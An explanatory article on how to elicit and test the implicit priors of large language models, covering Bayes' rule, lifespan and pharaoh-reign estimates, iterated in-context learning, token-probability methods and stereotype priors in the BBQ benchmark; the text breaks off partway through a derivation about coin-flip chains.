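# Implicit Priors in Large Language Models: How Background Assumptions Shape Decisions in Medicine, Finance and Law

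## What a prior is and why every estimate needs one

A prior is the set of probabilities that someone assigns to the possible answers to a question before considering the evidence of the case. A doctor has one before the test result comes back. Large language models also answer as if they had priors. These priors are implicit because nobody wrote them down, and an observer can only infer them from the pattern of a model's answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, illustrated the problem with a model that is given a description of a man and asked how long he will live. The estimate could depend only on the description, or also on background knowledge of how long people usually live.

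They asked because developers had begun to let models make decisions and act on their own in fields such as healthcare, finance and legal services, where a mistaken or biased decision can do serious harm. A hospital or bank that relies on such a model needs to know which assumptions shape its answers, because every answer includes assumptions, even when nobody asked for them.

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to compute which words are likely to come next in a piece of writing. It writes an answer by adding one word after another. The text that the user supplies is the prompt. In-context learning means that the model uses facts or examples in the prompt to shape its answer, while the numbers inside the model that were set during training stay the same. An agentic system is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools or acting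 on other systems. For example, it might read a loan application, look up the applicant's record and draft the decision.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how a prior and a piece of evidence combine. Write $h$ for a possible answer (a hypothesis) and $d$ for the evidence (the data):

$$p(h \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(d)}$$

Here $p(h)$ is the prior. The likelihood, $p(d \mid h)$, is how probable the observed evidence would be if $h$ were true. The posterior, $p(h \mid d)$, is the probability of $h$ given the evidence. The denominator is the same for every $h$ and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

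People often confuse the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a given answer is true, with the posterior, which is the probability that the answer is true given the evidence. Calculating the posterior from the likelihood requires a prior.

For two rival answers the denominator cancels, which leaves the odds form of the rule:

$$\frac{p(h_1 \mid d)}{p(h_2 \mid d)} = \frac{p(d \mid h_1)}{p(d \mid h_2)} \times \frac{p(h_1)}{p(h_2)}$$

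The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the evidence is under one answer than under the other. Someone who knows only the likelihood ratio knows how far to move, but not where to start from. (A doctor who reads a positive test without asking how rare the disease is makes exactly this mistake.)

This description can be useful even if a language model doesn't carry out the calculation internally. Zhu and Griffiths assumed that a model answers roughly as a Bayesian reasoner would, and listed that assumption as a limitation of their method.

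### A lifespan from an age alone

Suppose the prompt contains only the man's current age $t$, and the question is his total lifespan $T$. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) analyzes this case with a simple likelihood, which assumes that a stranger is equally likely to meet him at any point in his life. The probability of meeting him at age $t$ is then $1/T$ if $T$ is at least $t$, and zero otherwise.

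The maximum likelihood estimate is the answer that makes the observed evidence most probable, without using a prior. Since $1/T$ is largest when $T$ is smallest, this method predicts that every man will die at his current age, whether he is 18 or 80.

One tempting repair is a prior that assumes as little as possible. The scale-free prior gives each lifespan a probability proportional to $1/T$. Under it the ranges from 1 to 10 years, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 all start out equally likely, and it makes no difference whether one counts in days or in years. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to $1/T^2$, and the probability that the man lives past some age $x$ works out as

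$$P(T > x \mid t) = \frac{t}{x}, \qquad x \ge t$$

This equals one half when $x = 2t$, so the median estimate is twice the present age: 36 for the man of 18 and 160 for the man of 80. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Caves (2000) applied the same rule to a woman on her 50th birthday, which gave her an even chance of passing 100 and a one-in-three chance of passing 150. Caves was criticizing the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had recommended the rule for the Berlin Wall, the human species and himself. A scale-free prior suits a quantity whose size we know nothing about, so it is a poor choice for human lifespans, whose typical length we know.

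A life table supplies the missing scale. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) applies the 2024 death rates to 100,000 hypothetical newborn boys, of whom 225 die at age 36 and 2,944 at age 81. To estimate a man's lifespan, we take the number of deaths at each age from his present age upward, divide each number by the age at death (which applies the likelihood $1/T$), and find the age at which the running total reaches half of the final sum. The estimate is about 77 for the man of 18 and about 88 for the man of 80. The same steps give about 76 and 88 with the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates for 2023.

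The odds form shows how much of this comes from the prior. Doubling the younger man's age gives 36, and the likelihood ratio favours that answer over 81 by 81/36, or 2.25. The prior odds from the table are 2,944 to 225, or about 13 to 1, in favour of 81. Dividing 13 by 2.25 leaves posterior odds of nearly 6 to 1 for 81, so the prior outweighs the evidence for an early death.

The likelihood can also be disputed. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), the second paper with that title, argues that the $1/T$ should be left out of a prediction once the age is known. A man who lives to 90 is alive for three times as long as a man who dies at 30, so we are three times as likely to meet him by chance. The chance of an encounter therefore grows in proportion to $T$, which cancels the $1/T$ and leaves the prior with every lifespan below the present age removed. Actuaries reason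 this way about a man whose age they know, and it is the better reading of a prompt that asks about "a random 18-year-old man". On this reading, the median for the younger man rises to about 81, while the older man's stays at about 88. Maximum likelihood now gives no answer, because every lifespan of 18 years or more is equally consistent with his being alive at 18.

| What goes into the estimate | Man aged 18 | Man aged 80 |
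|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 1/T, no prior | 18 | 80 |
| Likelihood 1/T, scale-free prior | 36 | 160 |
| Likelihood 1/T, US male deaths of 2024 | about 77 | about 88 |
| Survival to present age, US male deaths of 2024 | about 81 | about 88 |

Even using a life table means assuming that the death rates of a single year will continue to apply, though a man who is 18 now will live most of his life under later ones. For example, male life expectancy at birth rose from 75.8 years in 2023 to 76.5 in 2024, according to Arias and colleagues.

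So the single fact in the prompt is compatible with 18, 36, 77 and 81, and reading the prompt more carefully would not show which to choose. Any sensible answer therefore needs a prior, and the useful questions are which prior the model used and whether it fits the man in question.

### How people answer the same questions

Griffiths and Tenenbaum wanted to know which priors people bring to such questions. They asked 350 undergraduates, in two groups, to predict a total from a single number. In one question, students assessing a man's insurance case predicted his lifespan from his current age. In others, they predicted a film's final takings from its earnings to date, and the length of a pharaoh's reign from the years he had already ruled. Each student saw one of five possible numbers per question (for lifespans 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96). The researchers then compared the median answer for each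 number with the Bayesian prediction from real data: a complete life table, 5,302 films and 126 pharaohs. They did not adjust these predictions to fit the students' answers.

The three quantities make a good test because each calls for a different rule. Lifespans form roughly a bell curve, which the researchers put at a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation of about 16. The best guess for a young man's lifespan is therefore near the mean, and for a very old man's it is just above his current age. Film takings follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums, so the best guess is a fixed multiple of the takings so far, about one and a half. A film that has taken $6 million should end near $9 million. Reigns follow an Erlang distribution, a lopsided curve with a thinning tail, so the best guess adds a fixed number of years to the reign so far. Using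 one rule for all three would cause large errors, such as predicting from the film rule that a ten-year-old girl will die at 15.

The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions for lifespans, film takings, poem lengths, film running times and terms in the US House of Representatives. They did not apply the same rule to every quantity, and a single scale-free prior did not fit their answers.

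With the pharaohs they went wrong in an instructive way. Their predictions had the right shape and were too high. The researchers asked another 35 undergraduates how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median reply was 30 years. That reply corresponds to an Erlang parameter of 17.9, whereas the historical reigns give about 9.34, which implies a median reign of about 16 years. In the prediction rule the difference amounts to adding 12.4 years to the reign so far where 6.5 would be right. A pharaoh with 11 years on the throne then gets about 23 years in all, against 17 or 18 on the correct figure. When the researchers put the students' own figure into the calculation, the predictions matched the answers closely. The students had reasoned well from a wrong number, perhaps because they thought of modern monarchs and did not adjust far enough for the shorter lives of ancient Egypt. (GPT-4,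 the model that Zhu and Griffiths tested, gave more appropriate answers about pharaohs than people do.)

Researchers disagreed about the true distribution of telephone hold times, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum worked backwards from people's answers to find the prior that would best explain them, which was a power law. Finding an implicit prior in a language model also requires inferring, from its answers, the assumptions that would produce them.

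It is less clear how much the experiment proves about any one person's thinking. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, pointed out that the striking agreement was found in averages over many people. In the journal version they conjectured that averaging produced most of the accuracy, and they built simple rules of thumb for individuals to test the idea. Marcus and Davis (2013) questioned the wider claim that human thought comes close to optimal probabilistic inference. The point about averages also applies to language models. The median of a hundred answers from a model may be sensible even when many of them are poor, and a patient or borrower usually gets only one answer.

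### Four faults

When a model's answer looks wrong, or looks right for doubtful reasons, the cause may be any of four faults. Each fault needs a different test and remedy.

The prior may be wrong for the population, as in the pharaoh error. Life tables show how large this kind of error can get. According to Arias and colleagues, an American man aged 20 can expect to live to about 77, but the figure is about 69 for American Indian and Alaska Native men and about 84 for Asian men (both groups excluding Hispanics). A model that applied the national figure to everybody would overestimate by about eight years for the first group and underestimate by about seven for the second. At 80, the two groups have almost the same life expectancy, 10.7 and 10.8 more years, though the statisticians had to model mortality at these ages because they lacked reliable Medicare data for either group. An auditor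 who tested the model only on old men could therefore miss the error.

A prior can also be accurate but have the wrong weight. Its weight is the number of observations it counts for when someone updates it with new data. Suppose that a care home has 200 male residents aged 80 and that 40 of them, or 20%, die within a year. The rate in the national table is 5.4%. If the model's prior is the national rate and counts for 100 observations, its revised estimate for the home is (5.4 + 40)/300, or about 15%. If the prior counts for 10,000 observations, the estimate is under 6%, barely above the national rate. The right weight depends on how closely the home resembles the country. Asking the model for the national rate would not reveal a wrong weight, because the answer would be 5.4% in both cases.

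Sometimes the problem is that nobody disclosed the prior. If a pension adviser's software estimates that a man of 18 will live to 77, the adviser cannot tell where the number came from. It could be the median from the 2024 male life table with the likelihood $1/T$, the table's average age at death for men who reach 18 (77.3), or the result of another method applied to another population. The estimate may be good, but the adviser cannot check whether it suits this client or notice when it does not suit the next one.

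Accuracy checks cannot detect the last fault. Life tables differ by race and sex, so using race can make an estimate more accurate. But where a rule forbids an insurer to price by race, a model that infers a customer's race and adjusts its estimate accordingly breaks the rule, however accurate its predictions are. Improving such a prior makes the model better at pricing by race. Testing for this fault requires checking what the decision is based on, which an error rate does not show.

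### Priors and preferences

A prior concerns what is likely. A preference concerns what somebody wants, or which mistakes they would pay most to avoid. The two meet in every decision. In the standard account a decision-maker picks the action $a$ with the highest expected value,

$$\sum_h p(h \mid d)\,U(a, h)$$

where $U(a,h)$ is how good the result of $a$ would be if $h$ were true. The prior acts through the probabilities $p(h \mid d)$ and the preference sits in $U$.

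The man of 80 shows how easily an observer can mistake one for the other. Among men of that age in the 2024 table, half die before about 88. If he asks how long he will probably live, 88 is a fair answer. If he asks to what age his savings should last, and he dreads running out, a careful planner might choose the age that only one in ten of these men outlives, which is about 96 in the same table. Both answers rest on the same beliefs about survival, but someone who saw only the second might conclude that the planner was far too optimistic about old men's health.

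Even reporting a median involves a preference. The median is the best single guess when overestimating by five years is as bad as underestimating by five years. If one error is worse, a different point on the same curve is a better guess. A tester can separate belief from preference by changing the stakes while holding the facts of the case fixed. The recommended savings horizon can and should change, but the stated probability that the man reaches 96 should stay the same. If that probability changes with the stakes, a preference has influenced what the model presents as a belief.

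## How to elicit a model's prior

Before testing whether a model's prior is wrong, weighted too heavily or forbidden, a tester has to find out what it is. The table lists four methods for doing this, in order of effort. The request counts are for one quantity, such as male lifespan.

| Method | Access needed | Requests to the model | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | Text answers | 1 to about 100 | The stated prior differs from the one behind the model's other answers |
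| Sampling many answers | Text answers and control of randomness | 100 or more | The answers bunch around one value |
| Iterated in-context learning | The same, plus a likelihood for the evidence | About 1,200 | The answers are not random draws from the posterior |
| Inference from token probabilities | The model's probabilities for possible next words | 10 to a few hundred | The result depends on the wording of the prompts |

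### Asking directly

The simplest method is to ask the model for the distribution itself, for example the probabilities that a man picked at random dies before 60, in his sixties, in his seventies and so on. Anyone with a chat window can do this, and a doctor or banker can understand the answer.

When a model is asked for a prior, its reply often repeats the beliefs stated in the prompt. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), researchers told a model that they had no information about a coin, and it returned a flat prior, Beta(1,1). When they said they were quite confident the coin was fair, it returned Beta(5,5), which peaks at one half. (A Beta distribution describes a belief about a proportion, and the sum of its two numbers gives the weight of that belief in coin flips.) After eight heads in ten flips, the flat prior puts the chance of heads at 75%, while Beta(5,5) puts it at 65%. The model only translated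 the researchers' beliefs into formulas, so the exercise shows little about what it would assume on its own.

Hints can also enter a prompt less visibly. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) asked six models from three providers, each with and without a reasoning mode, how strongly various features affect an outcome. The prompts included a short block of hints that the researchers had written. The paper concedes that the direction of the effects therefore came partly from the researchers, while the sizes and uncertainties came from the models.

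*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) uses a more careful prompt. Its prompt about heart disease calls for at least two alternative sets of priors, with reasons, strengths, weaknesses and a level of confidence. The reasons help a specialist catch an obvious mistake, but they don't prove that the model's other answers rest on the same reasoning.

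There is good evidence that a model's stated and implicit beliefs can differ. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, asked models to predict the values of an unknown function from very few data points. Even with no data points, the predictions followed trends, such as straight lines or steady rises, that the models could not always describe in words. Kim (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families for explicit probabilities over options in travel, restaurants and products. The results led Kim to question whether every language model has a single fixed prior to elicit, which researchers assume when they use models as stand-ins for survey respondents.

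Sometimes a model will not give a definite answer. When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 directly when superhuman AI would arrive, most replies began by apologizing for being unable to predict such things. The more informative ones gave ranges as wide as 2040 to 2100.

### Sampling many answers

The tester can request a single answer a hundred times, each in a separate conversation, and plot the results instead of requesting a distribution. The temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of words, is set to 1 so that the program picks each word with the probability the model computed for it. Near 0, the program almost always picks the most probable word.

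A histogram of a model's answers shows its prior only if each answer is a random draw from that prior. When asked how long a man will live, most people give their best guess, and a model may do the same. It could then answer 77 a hundred times whether it was nearly certain of the man's lifespan or very unsure.

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, measured the size of this problem using 448 tasks with a known correct distribution, such as drawing from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18, or giving a possible number of failures among six components with stated failure rates. They sent each task to each model 100 times and compared the answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A model failed a task only if the p-value fell below 0.0001, so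 small discrepancies did not cause a failure.

GPT-5.4 passed 15.18% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.70%. The best model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed 32.64%, while an ordinary random number generator passed them all. With only two answers per problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.76%, because two numbers are rarely enough to show that a model's answers don't fit a distribution. A tester who checks only a few replies will therefore miss these failures.

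The benchmark tests sampling rather than priors, because its prompts describe the distribution or the process that produces it. Still, a model that cannot sample from a distribution specified in its prompt is unlikely to sample faithfully from an implicit prior.

Higher temperatures help somewhat. On the text and code problems, Nemotron's pass rate rose from 5.23% at a temperature of 0.1 to 39.57% at 1.2. Letting models reason before answering produced small gains in most cases. Qwen3.5-35B kept repeating a single number in its final answers, while its reasoning text contained a much wider spread of candidates. But collecting the numbers from the reasoning text does not help every model, and it made the results of Nemotron and DeepSeek V3.2 much worse.

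A tester should request each number separately, even though requesting them all in one reply would save money. Lei and Cooper compared separate and joint requests for the values of a function at different points. In a joint reply, each value depended on the ones before it, and the values were more consistent with each other but fitted the original observations less well. Their task was not repeated sampling, but the same dependence arises whenever a model writes a list.

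### Iterated in-context learning

Iterated in-context learning elicits a model's prior by turning each of its answers into the evidence for the next question. Researchers first used chains of this kind to study how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. Psychologists then used them to find people's priors, and Zhu and Griffiths applied the method to a language model.

1. Choose a first piece of evidence, $d_0$.
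2. Put the current evidence $d_{t-1}$ into a fresh prompt, ask for the quantity of interest, and record the answer $h_t$.
3. Draw new evidence $d_t$ from the likelihood $p(d \mid h_t)$ with an ordinary random number generator.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Run many chains from different starting values and collect the last answer of each.

Zhu and Griffiths explained the method with a chain of lifespan predictions that uses illustrative numbers. In round 1, the tester asks how long a 20-year-old man will live, and the model answers 65. The tester then draws a random age between 1 and 65, as if meeting the man at a random moment of his life, and gets 51. In round 2, the tester asks about a 51-year-old man, the model answers 78, and the draw between 1 and 78 gives 32. In round 3, the model answers 89 for a 32-year-old man, and the next draw gives 11. An age of 11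 is very little evidence about lifespan, so the model has to rely almost entirely on background knowledge to answer.

This procedure is a Gibbs sampler, a standard way to sample from the joint distribution of two variables by drawing each in turn, given the current value of the other. Here the variables are the evidence $d$ and the answer $h$, and their joint distribution is $p(d,h) = p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$. The random number generator draws $d$ given $h$, and the model draws $h$ given $d$, provided that it samples from its posterior.

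The prior is then the stationary distribution, which means that another round leaves it unchanged. Suppose the current answers already follow $p(h)$. The evidence that they generate follows $p(d)$, and the distribution of the next answers is

$$\sum_d p(h \mid d)\,p(d) = \sum_d p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = p(h)$$

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities $p(d \mid h)$ add up to one for any given $h$. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that chains of Bayesian learners converge to the learners' prior, as *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts. An experiment the same year agreed with the theory. Each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers, and within four generations the answers formed a rising straight line, whatever relationship the chain started with.

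A small example shows how the starting value loses its influence. Suppose that every man lives to either 40 or 80, that the model's prior gives 40 a probability of 20%, and that the prompt reveals only whether the man is under 40. Someone who dies at 40 is under 40 whenever we meet him, and someone who dies at 80 is under 40 half the time. If the man is under 40, Bayes' rule gives a one-in-three chance that he will die at 40, and if he is older the chance is zero. Start every chain from a lifespan of 40, and the share of chains that answer 40 falls to 33%, then 22%, then 20.4%. Start them all from 80, and the share rises to 17%, 19.4% and 19.9%. Both sets of chains approach the prior of 20%. (If the model always gave the more probable answer, every chain would end at 80 and the tester would record a false prior, a danger that *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines.)

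The likelihood the tester chooses in step 3 should match how the model interprets the prompt. Suppose the tester draws ages evenly up to the last answer, but the model treats the age only as proof that the man has lived that long. The chain then converges to the prior multiplied by $h$, which favours long lives. For a bell curve with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 16, this adds only about three years to the mean. For the historical reigns of pharaohs, it would raise the mean from about 19 years to 28.

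### What Zhu and Griffiths found with GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths published their results in 2024 and tested a model that is now old. It was gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, according to the conference version, and its training data ended in December 2023. They set the temperature to 1 and ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity. They asked the model for a single number without explanation to get quick, intuitive answers.

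| Quantity | Starting values | Rounds to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a cause that produces an effect | Pairs of 0.3 and 0.7 | 7 |
| Strength of a cause that prevents an effect | Pairs of 0.3 and 0.7 | 8 |
| Bias of a coin | 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 1 |
| Male lifespan | Maximum of 150 years | 2 |
| Film takings | Maximum of $3,000 million | 11 |
| Length of a poem | Maximum of 200 lines | 10 |
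| Reign of a pharaoh | Maximum of 100 years | 8 |
| Running time of a film | Maximum of 800 minutes | 5 |
| Baking time of a cake | Maximum of 120 minutes | 3 |

The researchers judged convergence for the causal strengths with a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. Film takings did not converge until round 11 of 12, so a tester who used 12 rounds for another quantity could easily stop before it converged.

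**Causal strengths.** The prompts told a story about genes. They gave the number of DNA fragments in which a gene had switched on, out of 16 fragments without a certain protein and 16 with it. GPT-4 then estimated the same thing for 100 unexposed fragments, and how many of 100 fragments with the gene off would switch on after exposure. These answers give the strength of the background causes, $w_0$, and of the protein, $w_1$. If both can switch the gene on independently, it stays off only when both fail, so

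$$p(\text{gene on} \mid \text{protein}) = 1 - (1 - w_0)(1 - w_1)$$

With $w_0 = 0.3$ and $w_1 = 0.7$, the gene switches on in 79% of exposed fragments, or about 13 of 16. When the protein instead prevents the gene from switching on, the probability that it switches on is $w_0(1 - w_1)$.

Yeung and Griffiths (2015) found that people tend to expect a cause to be strong but have no firm expectation about background causes. GPT-4's distributions looked much the same. They also resembled human ones in four other stories, about pencil detectors, allergy medicines, dogs that wag their tails to music, and psychics.

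Zhu and Griffiths then tested whether the elicited prior could predict other judgments. They gave GPT-4 new causal problems with the same gene story and groups of 8, 16 or 32 fragments. They compared its answers with those of three Bayesian calculations that differed only in the prior: the elicited prior, a uniform prior, and a "sparse and strong" prior, which gives higher probability to few causes with large effects. They measured the differences by root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), roughly the typical size of the error on a scale from 0 to 1.

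For causes that produce an effect, the RMSD was 0.19 with the elicited prior, 0.21 with the uniform prior and 0.25 with the sparse and strong prior. For preventive causes, the uniform prior did slightly better than the elicited one (0.26 against 0.27). The elicited prior correlated more strongly with the preventive answers (0.79 against 0.72), so it ranked the cases better even though its predictions were slightly further off. Zhu and Griffiths concluded that they had recovered GPT-4's implicit prior. That seems too strong, since the elicited prior beat the uniform one by only 0.02 for causes that produce an effect and was worse by 0.01 for preventive causes. Still, this is the only part of their study that checks the elicited prior against separate decisions.

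**Coin flips.** Each prompt gave the results of ten flips, and GPT-4 predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The answers moved towards a U-shaped distribution, in which most coins land nearly always on heads or nearly always on tails. People's chains drift the same way when they estimate how often each of two words is used to name an object. The table lists convergence after one round, although the paper describes gradual movement. This is probably because a Mann–Whitney test detects a general shift up or down, not an even spread towards both ends. Zhu and Griffiths did not check whether this prior predicts other answers, because it has only a weak effect on estimates of proportions.

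**Everyday quantities.** For all six everyday quantities, Zhu and Griffiths drew the evidence evenly between a minimum and the last answer. They compared GPT-4's results with human ones by eye, because the human results existed only as published graphs. The peaks matched, and GPT-4 did better than people on the pharaohs. GPT-4's priors were often less variable than human ones. This could be the bunching that Abaskohi and colleagues measured in later models, or it could simply be because the human distributions combine people who disagree with each other.

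**Speculative events.** The last experiment covered three events for which GPT-4 was reluctant to give a date when asked directly. Each prompt gave a year for an earlier milestone and asked when the event would follow. The milestones were human-level AI for superhuman AI, fully renewable energy for zero carbon emissions, and a Moon colony for a Mars colony. The program drew each new milestone year uniformly at random between 2024 and GPT-4's last answer. The median years were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. The chains converged after five, five and nine rounds, respectively.

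In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated an even chance of superhuman AI by 2047. GPT-4's agreement with the survey is weak evidence about the future, since the model had learned from text in which people discuss such dates. Every prompt also assumed that the earlier milestone would happen, and no milestone could fall before 2024. The experiment is still a good demonstration that chains can produce numbers when, asked directly, the model apologizes instead of answering.

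### Inference from token probabilities

Before a model adds a token (a word or part of a word) to its answer, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Someone who can read those probabilities does not need to estimate them from repeated samples. According to *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026), this method works even for a raw model that has not yet learned to answer questions reliably. The paper also recommends averaging over paraphrases to reduce the influence of any one wording. The main obstacle is that many commercial services do not release the probabilities.

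Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, used them to build priors for statistical models in medicine, finance and other fields. For each feature they wrote ten unfinished sentences, such as "The impact of age on income is", and read off the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Each sentence gives a score,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{positive}) + P(\text{negative})}$$

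If the two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, then $p$ is 0.75 and the score is about 1.1. The average score over the ten sentences became the centre of the prior for that feature, and the standard deviation became its width.

They then trained statistical models on deliberately unrepresentative samples, where a good prior should make up for some of what the data lack. Their token-based priors did better on 11 of 15 datasets than those from AutoElicit, which asks a model to state priors in the roles of many experts. On the income data, predictions scored 0.745 with the token-based prior and 0.514 with AutoElicit's, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. They attributed the difference to overconfidence in models' stated priors.

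Reading probabilities did not prevent overconfidence either. On data from a power plant, the token-based prior produced a mean squared error of about 510, compared with 47 for AutoElicit's prior and 24 for a generic prior that used no knowledge from any language model. On the stroke data, increasing the number of sentences from 10 to 15 lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.39. A more general problem is that this comparison measures how useful a prior is for prediction, while a tester wants to know which prior a model uses, and that prior may be harmful.

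### Separating the prior from the evidence

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, used token probabilities for that purpose. Their method builds on the odds form of Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition, so the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. Pick one of the possible answers as a reference. For prompt $i$, let $y_i$ be the model's log-probabilities for the other answers minus its log-probability for the reference. The model of the answers is then

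$$y_i = u + \delta_i + \eta_i$$

where $u$ contains the log prior odds, which are the same for every prompt, $\delta_i$ is the evidence in prompt $i$, and $\eta_i$ is random noise. They don't claim that a language model stores $u$ anywhere or carries out Bayesian inference. For them $u$ is a summary of how the model behaves.

They fitted $u$ by numerical optimization, though with their assumptions it also has a simple formula:

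$$\hat{u} = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \delta_i)}{m + \tau\sigma^2}$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $\tau$, which Cheng and colleagues set to 1, pulls the estimate slightly towards equal probabilities. With a few hundred prompts, the estimate is close to a plain average of the log-ratios after subtracting the evidence. The hard part is determining $\delta_i$, which nobody can look up, so they chose prompts in which the evidence should favour no answer.

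In their first prompts, they described random strings of letters as text encrypted with a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and asked for the shift, from 0 to 25. A random string may by chance look slightly more like English under one shift than another, but over many strings no shift has an advantage. A model with no bias toward any shift would therefore spread its probability evenly.

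None of the three models did. With 200 strings each, Google's two Gemma 3 models put more probability on small shifts, and the larger one put much of its probability on a single shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and gave more to large shifts. In a separate simulation, the method recovered a known prior, while a simple average of the outputs did not. However, the simulation supplied the correct evidence term, which a tester would not have for a real model.

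The second set of prompts came from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a collection of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Its ambiguous questions do not contain enough information for an answer, so the right choice is "unknown". For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which is forgetful. Cheng and colleagues sorted the options into those that fit the stereotype (S), those that go against it (A) and "unknown" (U), and estimated a separate prior for each of six topics, including age, disability and religion.

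The benchmark's usual bias score combines how often a model guesses with how one-sided its guesses are. For ambiguous questions, the score is the share of S answers minus the share of A answers. In an invented example, one model answers S 55% of the time, A 35% and U 10%, while another answers S 25% of the time, A 5% and U 70%. Both score 20 percentage points, but the first model guesses on 90% of questions and is only moderately one-sided, while the second guesses on 30% and follows the stereotype in five out of six guesses.

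Cheng and colleagues found that the larger Gemma model had similar bias scores for disability and religion but distributed its probability differently. On disability, it put little probability on "unknown" and much more on both of the other answers. On religion, it put most of its probability on "unknown", and the remainder leaned towards the stereotype. The smaller Gemma model often split its probability about equally between the other two answers, S and A, without a majority for "unknown". This gives a bias score near zero even though the text doesn't support the model's guesses. The difference matters to developers because one model needs to abstain more often and another needs to guess more even-handedly. Reporting three probabilities instead of one score reveals this difference, though a simple tally of the three kinds of answer would reveal much of it.

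Cheng and colleagues took the narrow credible intervals around these priors as a sign that the data identify the priors well. But the intervals in this model shrink as the number of prompts grows, even if individual prompts give very different results. Narrow intervals show that the average is precise, but it could still be an average over several distinct priors.

Two limits matter more for anyone testing a deployed system. The models were small, with one to four billion parameters (the internal numbers that training sets). Both experiments also held the evidence term constant, whereas a medical record or loan application contains a lot of evidence. Cheng and colleagues leave estimating that term to future work.

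### Testing a current model

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that applies iterated in-context learning to a 2026 frontier model. The GPT-4 results can't be assumed to hold for these newer models, since even two Gemma models of the same generation had different priors about ciphers. A hospital or bank that licenses a current model will have to elicit the priors itself.

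A full set of chains for one quantity takes only 1,200 short requests, less than 3% of the 44,800 in a single run of UnpredictaBench. Abaskohi and colleagues spent about $300 on all their experiments. Chains suit numerical quantities with a known likelihood, such as a lifespan given an age. For a choice among a few fixed answers, token probabilities are quicker if the provider releases them. Otherwise, separate repeated requests can replace them.

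Testers should keep their prompts as close as possible to those of the deployed system, whichever method they choose. Lei and Cooper kept the data points fixed and changed only the description of the function. A correct description improved the predictions and a wrong one made them worse, so the wording itself acted as a prior. A warning that the data did not settle the answer widened the spread of separately requested predictions, while an unrelated warning made little difference. A prior elicited with a bare question about "a random man" may therefore differ from the one the same model uses when a long prompt instructs it to act as a cautious pension adviser.

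## How to check that the result is a prior and that decisions follow it

A set of chains always ends in some distribution, whether or not the model used a prior to produce its answers. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu showed that a model can appear to have a strong prior about coins when it is only repeating the proportion of heads in its prompt. Even a real prior may have little to do with how the model diagnoses a patient or recommends a job candidate, so testers need to check both that the distribution reflects a prior and that the model's decisions follow it.

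### A false prior for coins

In the coin task, suppose the model always multiplies the number of heads by ten, so that 3 heads in ten flips become a prediction of 30 in 100. This is the maximum likelihood estimate. The program then flips a simulated coin with a 30% chance of heads ten times and puts the result into the next prompt. If $\omega_t$ is the number of heads in round $t$, the chain follows

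$$\omega_{t+1} \sim \text{Binomial}\left(10, \frac{\omega_t}{10}\right)$$

All heads and all tails are absorbing states, which a chain can enter but never leave. After ten tails, the model predicts 0 heads in 100, so the program flips a coin that never lands on heads, and the next prompt again contains ten tails. From any other count, each round has some chance of reaching one of these two states, so every chain eventually ends in one of them.

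The starting value determines how many chains end at each extreme. Ten flips of a coin with a 30% chance of heads produce 3 heads on average, so the average over many chains never changes. If all the chains start at 3 heads, their average is still 3 when they have all reached 0 or 10, so 30% of them must have ended at all heads and 70% at all tails.

To see how fast this happens, let $p_t = \omega_t/10$ and follow the quantity $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.25 for a fair coin and zero at both extremes. Ten flips have a variance of $p_t(1-p_t)/10$ around the old proportion, and therefore

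$$E[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})] = 0.9\,E[p_t(1-p_t)]$$

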